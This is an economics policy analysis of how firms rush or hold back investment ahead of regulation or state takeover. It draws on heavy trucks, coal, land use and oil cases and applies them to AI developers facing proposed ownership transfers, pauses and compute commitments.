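### Heavy trucks before the 2007 engine standard

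A US standard for truck engines is a much clearer example of a date trigger. In 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set strict limits on soot and nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The limits applied only to new engines, so trucks bought before they took effect were permanently exempt.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, found that truck sales spiked just before the standard took effect and slumped just after. They estimated normal monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015, given the oil price, the size of the economy, the year and the month. They then looked for months in which actual sales were unusually far from that estimate.

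Sales were about 4,450 trucks a month above the expected level for seven months before the standard, and about 5,230 a month below it for seven months afterwards. An average month in the data had about 14,400 sales, so the early purchases added roughly 30% a month and came to some 31,000 trucks in total, or about two months of normal sales. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins could not statistically distinguish the net effect from zero, which means buyers mostly changed when they bought trucks, not how many.

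Buyers avoided a modest cost. The EPA expected the standard to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while the industry expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. The largest trucks cost well over $100,000. A fairly small saving was enough to move many purchases because buying a truck a few months early costs little. Buyers had six years' notice but waited until near the end, since a truck bought years early would wear out sooner. The model of a fixed date predicts this pattern.

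The size of the spike is uncertain. The price of oil rose by 66% in 2007, which also affected truck sales. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had no good comparison group to separate the effect of the oil price from that of the standard, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time and Mexico followed a year later. Their estimate also depends on how many months they count as the period before the standard. It implies about 11,000 early sales with a five-month period and about 44,000 with a six-month period.

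The dates are another problem. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins date the standard from July 2007, so most of their spike falls in the first half of that year. But in March 2007, Smith and Lockridge (2007) wrote in *2007 Truck Market* that many buyers had already moved purchases from 2007 to 2006 and that manufacturers expected a bad year, and they reported an industry estimate of about 55,000 early purchases. Dealers had stocked up on trucks with the older engines, and sales from that stock might explain why the spike appears later in the sales data than in the trade press. Even so, the estimate of 31,000 probably misses part of the rush.

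The close match between spike and slump also calls for some caution, because the model gives each calendar year its own average. In the simpler version of the test, an unusually strong first half of 2007 must therefore come with a weak second half, regardless of what buyers did.

Other truck standards produced weaker or disputed effects. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier diesel standard, which the EPA had brought forward from 2004 to 2002. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no evidence as strong of early buying around that standard or those of 1998 and 2010. They suggest that the 2007 standard stood out because it cost the most and required unfamiliar technology that truckers perhaps didn't trust.

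The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. Its models of production and sales generally didn't support the idea of early buying, even in 2007. The disagreement is partly about whether cars are a fair comparison. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had considered and rejected this comparison because oil prices and the state of the economy affect car and truck buyers differently. A study can miss a real effect if its comparison group is poor, or find a false one if it has no comparison group.

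Interested parties have also taken sides. Truck manufacturers use forecasts of early buying to argue against new standards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers' Scare Tactic Just a Bunch of Hot Air* replies that four studies of the effect give different estimates of its size and timing. That criticism is fair about the size, but economists and trade journalists both describe a rush before the 2007 standard, so it seems more likely than not that some rush took place.

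The next major EPA standard, due in 2027, shows how doubt about a rule can change behaviour. In September 2022, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Is the Largest Truck Prebuy Ever on the Horizon?* reported that ACT Research, a research firm, forecast heavy early buying. Then the EPA reconsidered the rule, and for most of 2025 truckers didn't know whether it would go ahead. By January 2026, *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reported only that some fleets were considering a small amount of early buying. Other things changed over those years, so the comparison is loose, but the theory of waiting does predict less early buying when firms expect to learn the terms soon.

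### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) describe their paper, *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, as the first empirical test of Sinn's green paradox. They studied the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from American power plants. President George H. W. Bush signed the law in November 1990, and the limits began in January 1995. From then on, power companies needed an allowance for each ton they emitted, but they needed none for coal burned earlier.

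If the theory is right, mine owners should have cut their prices during those four years to sell more coal before demand fell. Power plants should have burned more coal and switched to coal with more sulphur, because its owners had the most to lose and would offer the largest discounts.

Di Maria and his co-authors tested this with data on coal deliveries. They compared the amount and type of coal delivered to two groups of plants. The older plants that the programme would regulate first had faced no federal limit until then, so they could burn more or dirtier coal if it became cheap. Newer plants already had to meet federal limits and had much less freedom to do so.

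Coal prices fell after the law passed. The older plants best able to buy on the open market burned significantly more coal, but the older plants as a whole didn't. They also didn't switch to dirtier coal, and seem to have used the open market to buy cleaner coal instead. Di Maria and colleagues conclude that the mechanism may have been operating, but that market conditions and other regulation stopped it from raising emissions.

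The evidence is stronger for the amount of coal than for its price. The study measures the price fall by comparing years, without a group of unaffected mines. Rail freight also became much cheaper in this period, after deregulation, which could have lowered the price of delivered coal even without the Acid Rain Program.

Several features of the power industry at the time made a rush difficult. Most coal plants already ran close to full capacity. They bought most of their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so a low price on the open market affected only part of what they used. State regulators set electricity prices according to each plant's costs, and plants had to meet all demand. In states where regulators had to approve a company's plan for complying with the new law, plants reduced the sulphur in their coal before 1995. These companies seem to have avoided anything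 that might annoy those regulators.

The law also gave plants no reward for burning more coal in the meantime. It in effect set a look-back date by basing each plant's free allowances on its fuel use in 1985–87, before Bush had proposed the programme. If the law had used 1991–94 instead, every extra ton of coal burned in those years would have earned a plant more allowances later.

For AI developers, the most relevant part of this case is that most plants couldn't take more coal, even though mine owners may well have wanted to sell it. Likewise, a developer that offers large discounts before a trigger will gain few customers if most potential customers have long contracts with a rival or need months to change their systems.

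### Avoiding a threshold

Economists call it bunching when an unusual number of firms stay just below the size at which a rule applies. Landowners in woodpecker country can do something similar with the age of their trees. Older stands attract the birds more, so an owner who always cuts at 40 years avoids the ages at which the risk is greatest. Cone did this when he halved his cutting age. He sacrificed the quality of his hunting land, just as a developer sacrifices something it values when it trains a smaller model to stay under a compute limit.

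A landowner who avoids the law by keeping woodpeckers away must go on cutting young trees for as long as the law stays in force.

People can also avoid a rule by making it harder for officials to see that they have crossed its threshold. Researchers surveyed landowners in Colorado and Wyoming after the government listed the Preble's meadow jumping mouse as a protected species. Adler reports that many owners seemed to refuse biologists access to their land because they feared that finding a mouse would restrict how they could use it. Some owners improved the mouse's habitat and others damaged it, and the researchers concluded that these effects cancelled each other out. A capability threshold could similarly encourage AI developers to delay testing.

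Firms could not avoid the Acid Rain Program's first-phase threshold because it applied to emissions from before anyone proposed the law. The phase covered plants whose emission rate had been above a certain level in 1985.

### What was moved forward and what lasted

The truck buyers of 2007 mostly moved purchases forward, and the slump afterwards roughly cancelled the spike. But each truck bought early kept its older, dirtier engine for the rest of its life. The published version of *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) puts the environmental damage from the early purchases at up to $118 million. So a rush can do lasting harm even if total sales don't change. Similarly, a developer that releases a model just before a safety rule may not increase the total number of models released, but that model could lack the required safeguards for as long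 as people use it.

The working paper also describes an effect that offsets part of the damage. Extra trucks increase competition for freight and lower the rates that truckers can charge. At those rates, the oldest trucks, which are usually the dirtiest, become unprofitable to run, so their owners retire them early.

Early action is harder to reverse on land. Owners near Tucson built about a year sooner, and many of them would presumably have built eventually. But Adler argues that empty land can still be protected later, and building on it removes that option. In North Carolina, Lueck and Michael estimate that early cutting between 1984 and 1990 removed roughly 5,000 to 15,000 acres of mature pine, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies under ideal conditions. The Act also saved some forest by stopping owners from cutting where birds already lived, and Lueck and Michael couldn't tell which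 effect was larger.

Exemptions from a new rule can have lasting effects even if nobody rushes to qualify for them. In the 1970s, Congress set sulphur limits for new coal plants but exempted existing ones. Di Maria and colleagues recount that owners kept their old boilers running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. Vehicle standards have a similar effect because they raise the price of new trucks, which makes it worthwhile to keep old ones on the road. A law that exempts existing AI models could lead developers to keep selling them when they would otherwise have replaced them.

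### Large, small and absent responses

The table covers the cases with statistical evidence.

| Case | Trigger | What early action avoided | Size of response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber near woodpeckers, 1984–90 | Arrival of a protected bird, with no fixed date | Nearly all restrictions, while the trees stayed young | Chance of harvest 50.9% instead of 44.1% for a 50-year-old stand | Loss of mature pine forest |
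| Timber near woodpeckers, 1993–97 | The same, under milder rules | Less than before | Little or none | No clear effect |
| Land near Tucson | Map of owl habitat, with restrictions months later | Limits on building | Development about a year earlier | Buildings, though many were probably coming anyway |
| Heavy trucks, 2007 | Fixed date | The new engine, for the life of the truck | About 31,000 early sales, though one study finds little effect | Older engines on the road, but no clear change in total sales |
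| Coal before 1995 | Fixed date, with plants chosen by their 1985 emissions | The need for allowances on coal burned earlier | Lower prices, but no general rise in coal use | No increase in emissions found |

How much people rush to act before a rule seems to depend most on the value of the exemption. Owners who cleared their land or bought an old-style truck escaped the rule for good. When Safe Harbor offered landowners with woodpeckers much of the same protection without any cutting, the rush to cut faded, though the change in who answered the survey may also explain part of the decline. An exemption is also worth less when the rule imposes a smaller burden. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins expect no rush before fuel-economy standards for trucks, because the EPA projects that buyers will save more on fuel than they pay for the new equipment.

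A rush happens only if the people who can hurry also profit from it. Private landowners stood to gain from an early harvest, but managers of public forests did not. AI developers clearly resemble the private landowners, because their owners would keep most of the income from an early release.

Even a firm with a strong motive must be able to act in time. Clearing a small lot takes days and ordering a truck takes months, but a coal plant already running at full capacity can't burn much more coal at any price. An AI developer can release a finished model or offer customers a longer contract within weeks, but it may be unable to get the chips and electricity to train a larger model before the trigger applies, however much it would pay.

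## Why the fear of a takeover can also slow investment

An owner facing regulation usually expects to keep the business and whatever profit the rule leaves, but an owner facing a takeover may lose the income from everything built so far. The threat of a takeover therefore removes the main reason for haste in the cases above, which was to secure an exemption. Truck buyers hurried before the 2007 engine standard because an old-style truck stayed exempt for life. A state that wants a share of AI profits has no reason to exempt the companies that already earn them, and the more a developer builds before the takeover, the more it has to lose.

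### Takeover risk as a discount rate

Investors value later income less than income today. At an interest rate r of 10%, a business that earns $1 billion a year forever is worth $10 billion, because $10 billion in the bank would pay the same. Now suppose there is also a yearly chance h that the state takes the business and pays nothing. If v is the yearly income, the business is worth:

v/(r + h)

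If h is also 10%, the price falls to $5 billion. The takeover risk lowers the price as much as a rise in the interest rate from 10% to 20% would. The owner loses half the value at once, even though the takeover is, on average, still ten years away.

The loss is smaller if the state pays compensation. If it pays a fraction c of what the business would be worth without the threat, which is v/r, the value becomes:

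v(1 + hc/r)/(r + h)

The business is then worth $7.5 billion if the state pays half, and the full $10 billion if it pays everything.

For comparison, the earlier examples used a 20% chance that a law would bind, which equals a takeover risk of about 11% a year when spread over two years.

The risk matters far more for assets that earn slowly over many years. The table applies the same 10% figures, with no compensation, to assets that each earn $1 billion a year for different lengths of time.

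| How long the asset earns | Value without takeover risk | Value with takeover risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $0.95bn | $0.91bn | 5% |
| 5 years | $3.9bn | $3.2bn | 20% |
| 15 years | $7.8bn | $4.8bn | 39% |
| Forever | $10bn | $5bn | 50% |

The threat of a takeover barely changes the value of a model that sells for about a year before a better one replaces it, but a data centre that has to earn its cost back over 15 years loses more than a third of its value. If the data centre takes two years to build, there is also an 18% chance that the state takes it before it earns anything.

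The table assumes the same risk every year, which is unlikely for AI because the half-share bill probably can't pass before 2029. If the risk is close to zero until then, a project that repays its cost in two years is nearly safe, while a data centre that opens in 2029 is exposed to the full risk.

### Taking profit sooner and building less

In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long showed that an owner who fears nationalization will extract a resource faster. The oil owner from the green paradox is indifferent between $100 for a barrel today and $105 next year. If there is a 10% chance that the state takes the field before next year, waiting is worth $94.50 on average, so he sells now.

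An oil owner can't pump as fast as he likes. He needs wells, pumps and pipelines, and he won't buy them if the state may take them before they pay for themselves. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) models both the incentive to extract sooner and the reluctance to invest. When the risk rises, owners at first pump faster with the equipment they have. Later they pump more slowly, because they have bought less new equipment. Over the long run, extraction slows if it needs a lot of capital and speeds up if it needs little. Cutting down a forest takes mostly labour, so the model predicts that owners who fear losing their property will cut trees sooner but may leave oil in the ground.

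An AI developer has to divide its computing capacity between serving customers, which earns money now, and training its next model, which earns money later. A developer that fears a takeover has reason to serve more customers and train less. It could also cut research staff or raise prices. Impatience for income might therefore slow an AI developer's technical progress, even though it makes an oil owner pump faster.

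Competition limits how far a developer can go in this direction. If customers switch to a better model within months, a developer that neglects its next model will soon have little income. And if that model is nearly ready, finishing it is a quick way to make money. So the threat probably has little effect on models due in the next few months, and mainly discourages research and data-centre construction that would pay off years later. Future models will need those data centres, so building fewer now slows later progress, as with the missing oil equipment.

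For a developer that faces an uncompensated takeover and can't influence whether it happens, the slowing effect is therefore likely to be the larger one. But growth can change the odds of a takeover, just as it can change the odds of regulation. If a developer cuts its yearly risk from 10% to 5% by becoming too important to disturb, a business that earns $1 billion a year forever is worth $6.7 billion instead of $5 billion. If its size attracts the state's attention and the risk rises to 15%, the value falls to $4 billion.

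### What oil and forests show

Bohn and Deacon tested their model by comparing countries. They defined expropriation as anything that cuts into an investor's claim to future earnings, including sudden taxes and unreliable courts. They couldn't observe the risk of expropriation directly, so they estimated it from each country's type of government and its record of revolutions, assassinations and other upheavals. They weighted these facts by how well they predicted investment across the whole economy, then checked whether the resulting index also predicted what happened to oil and forests.

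Oil companies drilled and pumped more where ownership was safer. A typical difference in the index between countries (one standard deviation) was associated with a 46% difference in the number of wells drilled and a 25% difference in the share of known reserves pumped each year. Forests shrank faster in riskier countries, as the model predicts for a resource that needs little capital. The published version, by Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports a large and statistically significant effect on both oil and forest use.

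These results are hard to apply to announced AI laws because they come almost entirely from differences between countries, and Iraq differs from Canada in many ways besides the safety of property. When Bohn and Deacon compared each country only with itself over time, the effect on drilling and pumping was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the index changed little within most countries. A new bill in Congress is a change within one country, and the study provides the least evidence about that kind of change.

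Some evidence also points to the short-run rush. Bohn and Deacon looked at 25 countries separately and found a clear link between risk and pumping in seven. When the risk rose, producers in West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey slowed down, while those in Iran, Iraq and Oman sped up. The last three countries had very low and unusually variable security scores, which may explain why owners there concentrated on the short run.

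Bohn and Deacon also split the index into its parts. Countries with more assassinations and guerrilla warfare pumped oil faster, but democracies also pumped faster than countries with most other types of government. One possible reading, they suggest, is that the type of government indicates how safe it is to buy equipment, and violence indicates how soon an owner might lose the oil. If this is right, a sudden alarm can cause a rush in an industry that already has its equipment, even where lasting insecurity keeps investment low.

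A later study follows individual oil and gas sites, which makes it easier to rule out other differences between countries. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2022) reports that the largest oil companies invest, produce and pay their taxes later where property rights are weak. Oil wells are an extreme case, because a company spends enormous sums on them first and then can't move them. A government can then demand better terms, knowing that the company won't leave, which economists call the hold-up problem. Investing and paying taxes later both leave less for the government to seize at the start.

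Rodriguez Acosta (2018), however, argues that weak property rights can lead to too much investment as well as too much extraction. The effect of takeover risk can also depend on whether the state takes over every firm at once. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, model several firms that share one resource when the state may exclude some of them but nobody knows which. They offer the model as an explanation for the mixed evidence. Each firm has a reason to hurry, because it may be excluded, and a reason to hold back, because it may be one of the few left. AI developers similarly share a pool of customers, so one developer's shutdown could benefit the others.

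### How long an investment lasts

In *The End of Oil*, Kellogg (2024) tried to measure which effect is stronger. He studied a fall in oil demand, which lowers the value of future sales without transferring the wells to anyone. But producers face a similar choice, because they can either sell more before the fall or stop drilling wells that won't have time to pay off.

Kellogg simulated the world oil market with demand shrinking to zero over 75 years. In one version producers foresee the whole decline, and in the other they never expect demand to fall any further. The difference shows the effect of anticipation. In his main case, foresight reduces total oil extraction by 4.8%, so lower investment reduces extraction more than the rush to extract early increases it.

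The balance depends on how long wells last and how patient their owners are. When Kellogg assumed that investments pay off immediately, foresight raised extraction by 2.3%. When he also gave every producer a low discount rate of 3%, the increase was 11%. Patient owners speed up more because they had been saving valuable oil for later, while impatient owners were already selling quickly. A constant takeover risk makes owners less patient, so by the same logic a later warning would bring forward less extraction.

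Shale oil is the closest match to an AI model. Production from a shale well falls by about 30% a year, compared with 8% for other wells, and in Kellogg's main case anticipation makes little difference to shale in either direction. The investment is too short-lived for a distant loss to matter much, and the owners aren't holding back much valuable oil. Conventional wells are more like data centres, and the lost investment matters much more for them.

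These results come from a model, and direct evidence on oil companies is divided. Kellogg notes that two studies of how the companies responded to the 2015 Paris climate agreement reached opposite conclusions about investment. One of them, the study by Bogmans and his co-authors, found that investment fell.

### The Middle Eastern concessions

The most famous claim about a rush before nationalization concerns the Western oil companies that controlled most Middle Eastern oil until the early 1970s. They operated under concessions, long agreements that let a company extract and sell a country's oil in return for payments to its government. The economists Ali Johany and Walter Mead argued in the late 1970s that the companies pumped quickly because they expected to lose these rights. Once governments took control, they could wait to sell the oil, so they pumped less and the price rose.

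Johany's thesis, *OPEC is not a cartel*, uses this to explain the 1973 price rise without a conspiracy among the members of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries. According to the thesis, growing doubt about their property rights had given the companies much higher discount rates than the governments. *OPEC and the price of oil*, an article making the same case, describes the change of control as a de facto nationalization that turned the companies into contractors.

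The oil companies had plenty of warning. Fattouh (2007) reports in *OPEC Pricing Power* that Egypt and Iran began to turn away from concessions as early as 1957, and that Iraq decided in 1964 to grant no more. In the early 1970s Algeria, Iraq and Libya chose full nationalization, while other governments took shares in the existing concessions. Between October and December 1973 the official price of the main Saudi crude rose from $3.65 to $11.65 a barrel.

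But demand for oil also grew fast between 1970 and 1973, and OPEC countries met most of the increase, so the companies would have pumped more even if they had felt secure. Governments acting together could also have cut output and raised prices whatever their discount rates. Fattouh lists the property-rights explanation among several rivals and says the evidence hasn't narrowed the disagreement.

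*What Motivates Oil Producers?* (Dahl and Yucel, 1991) tested the claim more directly. A producer that plans over time should pump more when interest rates rise, because money in the bank then grows faster. Dahl and Yucel estimated this response separately for the companies and the governments, based on the share of each country's output that each group controlled. They found a statistically reliable difference between the two groups only in Algeria and Indonesia. They also found no sign that either group responded to interest rates as the theory requires.

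That doesn't disprove the claim, because a test based on interest rates could easily miss a response to political risk. Dahl and Yucel also mention an opposing argument from the economist Morris Adelman, who thought that governments dependent on an unstable oil market should have been less patient than the companies. The claim is plausible but unproven, so it only weakly supports the idea that AI developers would rush before a takeover.

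### When compensation leads to overbuilding

If the state promises to pay for what it takes, owners have less reason to hold back investment, but the promise can also lead them to build things that aren't worth the cost. Suppose a landowner can put up a building for $80,000 that will be worth $100,000, and there is an even chance that the government will soon need the land for a road and knock the building down. On average the building is worth only $50,000 to society, which is less than it costs to build. But if the government pays full value, the owner gets $100,000 either way and so builds it.

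Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that full compensation is inefficient when the chance of a taking doesn't depend on how owners use their land. Paying nothing is efficient in that case, because owners then take the risk into account. When an owner's investment can change the government's decision, neither rule is generally efficient. Innes's landowners, for example, built early to make a taking less likely, and compensation can help in such cases by removing the reason to hurry.

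Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes the overbuilding result. In his model, the compensation rule doesn't affect how much landowners invest, but the landowners also decide how much land the government may acquire. The shareholders of an AI company would have no such control over a takeover, so his result probably doesn't apply to them.

The effect of compensation on AI developers depends on whether their assets remain useful after the state acts. If the trigger shuts a data centre down, then, as in the example of the road, full compensation would encourage developers to build data centres that are likely to stand idle, and to build them before the trigger. If the state takes ownership and keeps the data centre running, customers still benefit, so it is still worth building. Without compensation, developers may then build too little, and paying them corrects this.

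Owners also have to believe the state will pay. Rodriguez Acosta describes a company that refused a government's offer for its local operations, after which the government said nationalization wasn't negotiable. An owner who expects to bargain from that position will assume a low value of c, whatever the law requires.

### A transfer of half the shares

Under Sanders's plan, the state would take half of each company without paying the owners. He justifies this partly by arguing that the companies trained their models on public information without paying for it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). For the owners, losing half a company without payment is financially the same as losing all of it and being paid half its value. With both rates at 10%, the $10 billion business is worth $7.5 billion while the threat lasts.

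Owners would prefer half of a large company to half of a small one, but growth costs money, so whether they gain by growing before the transfer depends on what would otherwise happen to that money. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash and could spend it on a project worth $12 billion, and the owners know the transfer is coming.

- If the company builds the project, the owners end up with half of it, worth $6 billion.
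- If the cash stays in the company, they end up with $5 billion.
- If the company pays the cash out as a dividend before the transfer, they keep all $10 billion.

So the threat doesn't discourage owners from investing money that has to stay in the company, because the state will own half of that money even if it isn't invested. But if the owners can take the money out, the threat strongly discourages investment, because the project would have to be worth more than $20 billion to be the better choice. A law can limit such withdrawals, as Sanders's bill does for share buybacks.

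These figures assume the transfer is certain. If the owners think it has a 20% chance of happening, they expect to keep 90% of the project on average, so the project has to be worth only $11.1 billion to be better than the dividend, and the $12 billion project goes ahead. A bill that will probably fail therefore deters only projects that were barely worth doing.

Raising money from outside investors is a separate problem, because the bill makes a company match any later share issue with shares for the state. New investors would pay for a whole project and get roughly half of it. Selling the shares beforehand doesn't help, because the state then takes half of a larger total. A loan creates no new shares, so developers would have a reason to borrow instead. That could keep construction going, but it would leave them with more debt and more pressure to earn money quickly.

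The valuation date affects owners' incentives only if the state pays compensation, because the state can take half of a company's shares without valuing the company. If it pays based on the company's value on the day of the takeover, growth up to that day raises the payment, and owners might sign showy contracts to push up the share price. If it pays based on the value on the day of the announcement, later growth doesn't raise the payment, so owners have less reason to hurry and less reason to build.

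The threat can also lower the payment. If the state promises to pay half of the company's market price from just before the takeover, investors' fear of the takeover will already have lowered that price. The business in the example is then worth $6.7 billion, compared with $7.5 billion if the state pays half of what the company would be worth without the threat.

### The argument that ownership threats chill investment

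The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that state ownership, whether full or partial, would weaken the private investment and competition that made American technology companies successful. It says officials would decide which firms and products to support, and companies would spend their effort on pleasing those officials. As an example of the control that even a small stake can give, it says the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

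The institute could make this argument stronger, because the state would share in AI companies' successes but not in most of their failures. If a developer fails before it reaches the revenue threshold in Sanders's bill, its investors bear the whole loss. Suppose investors can put $10 billion into a new developer that has a 20% chance of being worth $60 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Their expected return is $12 billion, so they invest. If the state takes half of any company that succeeds, their expected return falls to $6 billion, and they don't invest.

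The oil evidence broadly supports this argument, since companies drill less and wait longer to invest where ownership is insecure. But the evidence comes from lasting differences in political risk, often between stable democracies and countries with coups and civil wars. It doesn't show that one unpassed bill in a country with secure property rights has a similar effect. With a 20% chance of the transfer, the investors in the example still expect $10.8 billion and go ahead.

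The institute does not measure lost investment. Its historical cases are airlines and communications, where the government already controlled prices or licences, so they show how companies behave under state control but provide little evidence of how the fear of it affects them. The institute also predicts that AI companies under state control would court officials and "build a moat around their products". If companies began doing this once a takeover seemed likely, the threat would shift their spending towards entrenchment and might not reduce the total.

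The institute also mentions reports that senior officials have talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about "partnerships" in which the government would get shares or part of the profits. It treats these as a softer form of nationalization. The effect on investment, though, depends more on the price the government pays than on whether the deal is called nationalization. A company that sells shares to the state at a fair price gets money to build with, but it gets nothing from an unpaid transfer.

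## What an AI developer can entrench, and how long it lasts

If a trigger law pushes developers to entrench themselves, as the R Street Institute predicts, they have to choose what to secure first. They could finish a model, rent more computing capacity, sign up customers or build their product deeper into customers' software. They could also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable chips could run a copy. Each would fare differently under the main kinds of state control.

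| What the developer secures | Officials order a shutdown | New models need approval | The state takes half the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model | It earns nothing while it is off | It stays on sale if the law exempts it | It keeps earning, and the old owners get half |
| Computing capacity and power | The developer still owes most of the payments | It can serve existing models | The capacity and the debts stay with the company |
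| Users and revenue | Income stops, and users may leave | Income continues from older models | The old owners get half the profit |
| Integration into customers' software | Customers without a backup press officials to relent | Customers have a reason to wait for the next model | The old owners get half the benefit |
| Published weights | Other people can go on running the model | Other people can go on running the model | The state gains no control over the copies |

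### A lead of seven weeks

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top place, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

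This count exaggerates how often companies lose the lead to each other. Epoch counts any rise in the top score, even if it is within the margin of error or a company is beating its own model, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini. Globaia, which uses the same index, finds that the record has still passed between companies 12 times since GPT-4's release, or once every few months.

Between January and May 2026, the best models that are free to download trailed the best closed models by only four months on average, or six on a stricter test, according to Epoch AI. The true gap may be wider, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

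Sales shift to new models almost as quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. Some of that revenue came from customers who had moved up from an older version of Claude, so a model that its owner couldn't replace might lose sales more slowly than this figure implies. Selling a model can also help rivals catch up. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably include other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers.

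A developer that rushes out a slightly better model normally leads for only a few weeks, because rivals keep releasing models. Some triggers would stop those releases. If a pause halted every American developer on the same day, whichever one was ahead would stay ahead of its American rivals until the pause ended. Chinese developers could keep going. Epoch AI found that their models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. At that pace they would need about seven months to catch up with the best American model. The pause in the superintelligence ban is the clearest case in which a capability lead would be worth rushing for, provided that the developer could keep selling its existing model.

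### Contracts that run to 2045

Agreements for computing capacity last much longer. One widely repeated figure for Anthropic's deals is $517 billion, from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an upper estimate for the 11 months to August 2026. Anthropic's 10 November filing to go public disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that about half of that, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030 and much of the rest runs to 2045. The two totals count different things, so they don't show that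 Anthropic's commitments nearly doubled in three months.

Some of the equipment comes on five-year leases, each about 37 times as long as the median lead on Epoch's index. A long contract protects a developer against rivals who want the same chips, but it offers little protection against the state, because the developer must pay whether or not officials let it use what it has rented. In September, Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus that put spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of that could not be cancelled or was due regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

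Some of these commitments are less rigid. Of the $895.4 billion total at the time of a 2 November filing, $213.8 billion depended on termination rights or on conditions such as financing, completed facilities and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). A trigger law might therefore free a developer from some of its obligations, but the developer would also lose the data-centre capacity.

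How much a pause would hurt a developer depends on what it uses its chips for. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion computing bill on training, research and its own use of Claude. If a pause on development stopped the research, up to two-thirds of the bill would pay for idle machines. Anthropic says that customers want more than it can supply, so it could presumably sell them some of the spare capacity, unless it was also ordered to stop serving them.

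A developer can't secure much of this capacity at short notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys it 12 to 18 months ahead, far longer than the 90 days Sanders's ownership bill leaves between enactment and the tax. But a developer that expects the threat to stay credible for two or more years would have time to buy. Buying at short notice also costs more. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, which it said cost much more than its long-term deals.

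Once the developer signs the contracts, slowing down becomes harder. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies committing money on this scale are betting on speed and won't be able to slow down.

The debts also give other powerful companies a reason to oppose a shutdown. In a $63 billion deal announced in October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom could owe as much as $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The lenders could try to lease the chips to someone else, but these chips suit fewer users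 than Nvidia's. If officials shut down every large developer at once, the lenders might find almost no one to take the chips.

Power is probably the longest-lasting part of a data centre, since an owner can replace worn-out chips and keep the electricity supply. Developers now spend heavily on it. Anthropic made $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators in September, according to a Financial Times report cited by Observer, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company pledged to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would not exempt half-finished sites, so only a project completed before it began would keep its value.

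### What keeps a customer

A developer can increase its revenue much faster than it can build data centres. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. But its customers have not made long commitments to it, as it has to its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time.

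Customers stay with a developer mainly because of the cost of switching. Suppose an insurer pays developer A $2 million a year for a model that reads claims. Its staff have built 200 automated tasks around the model, and moving to developer B would mean rewriting and retesting them all at $3,000 each, or $600,000 in total. (These numbers are invented.) If B releases a better model worth an extra $1 million a year to the insurer, but A catches up after seven weeks, the advantage is worth only about $135,000, so the insurer stays. If B instead offers equal quality at 40% less, the insurer saves $800,000 a year by moving and recovers the cost in nine months.

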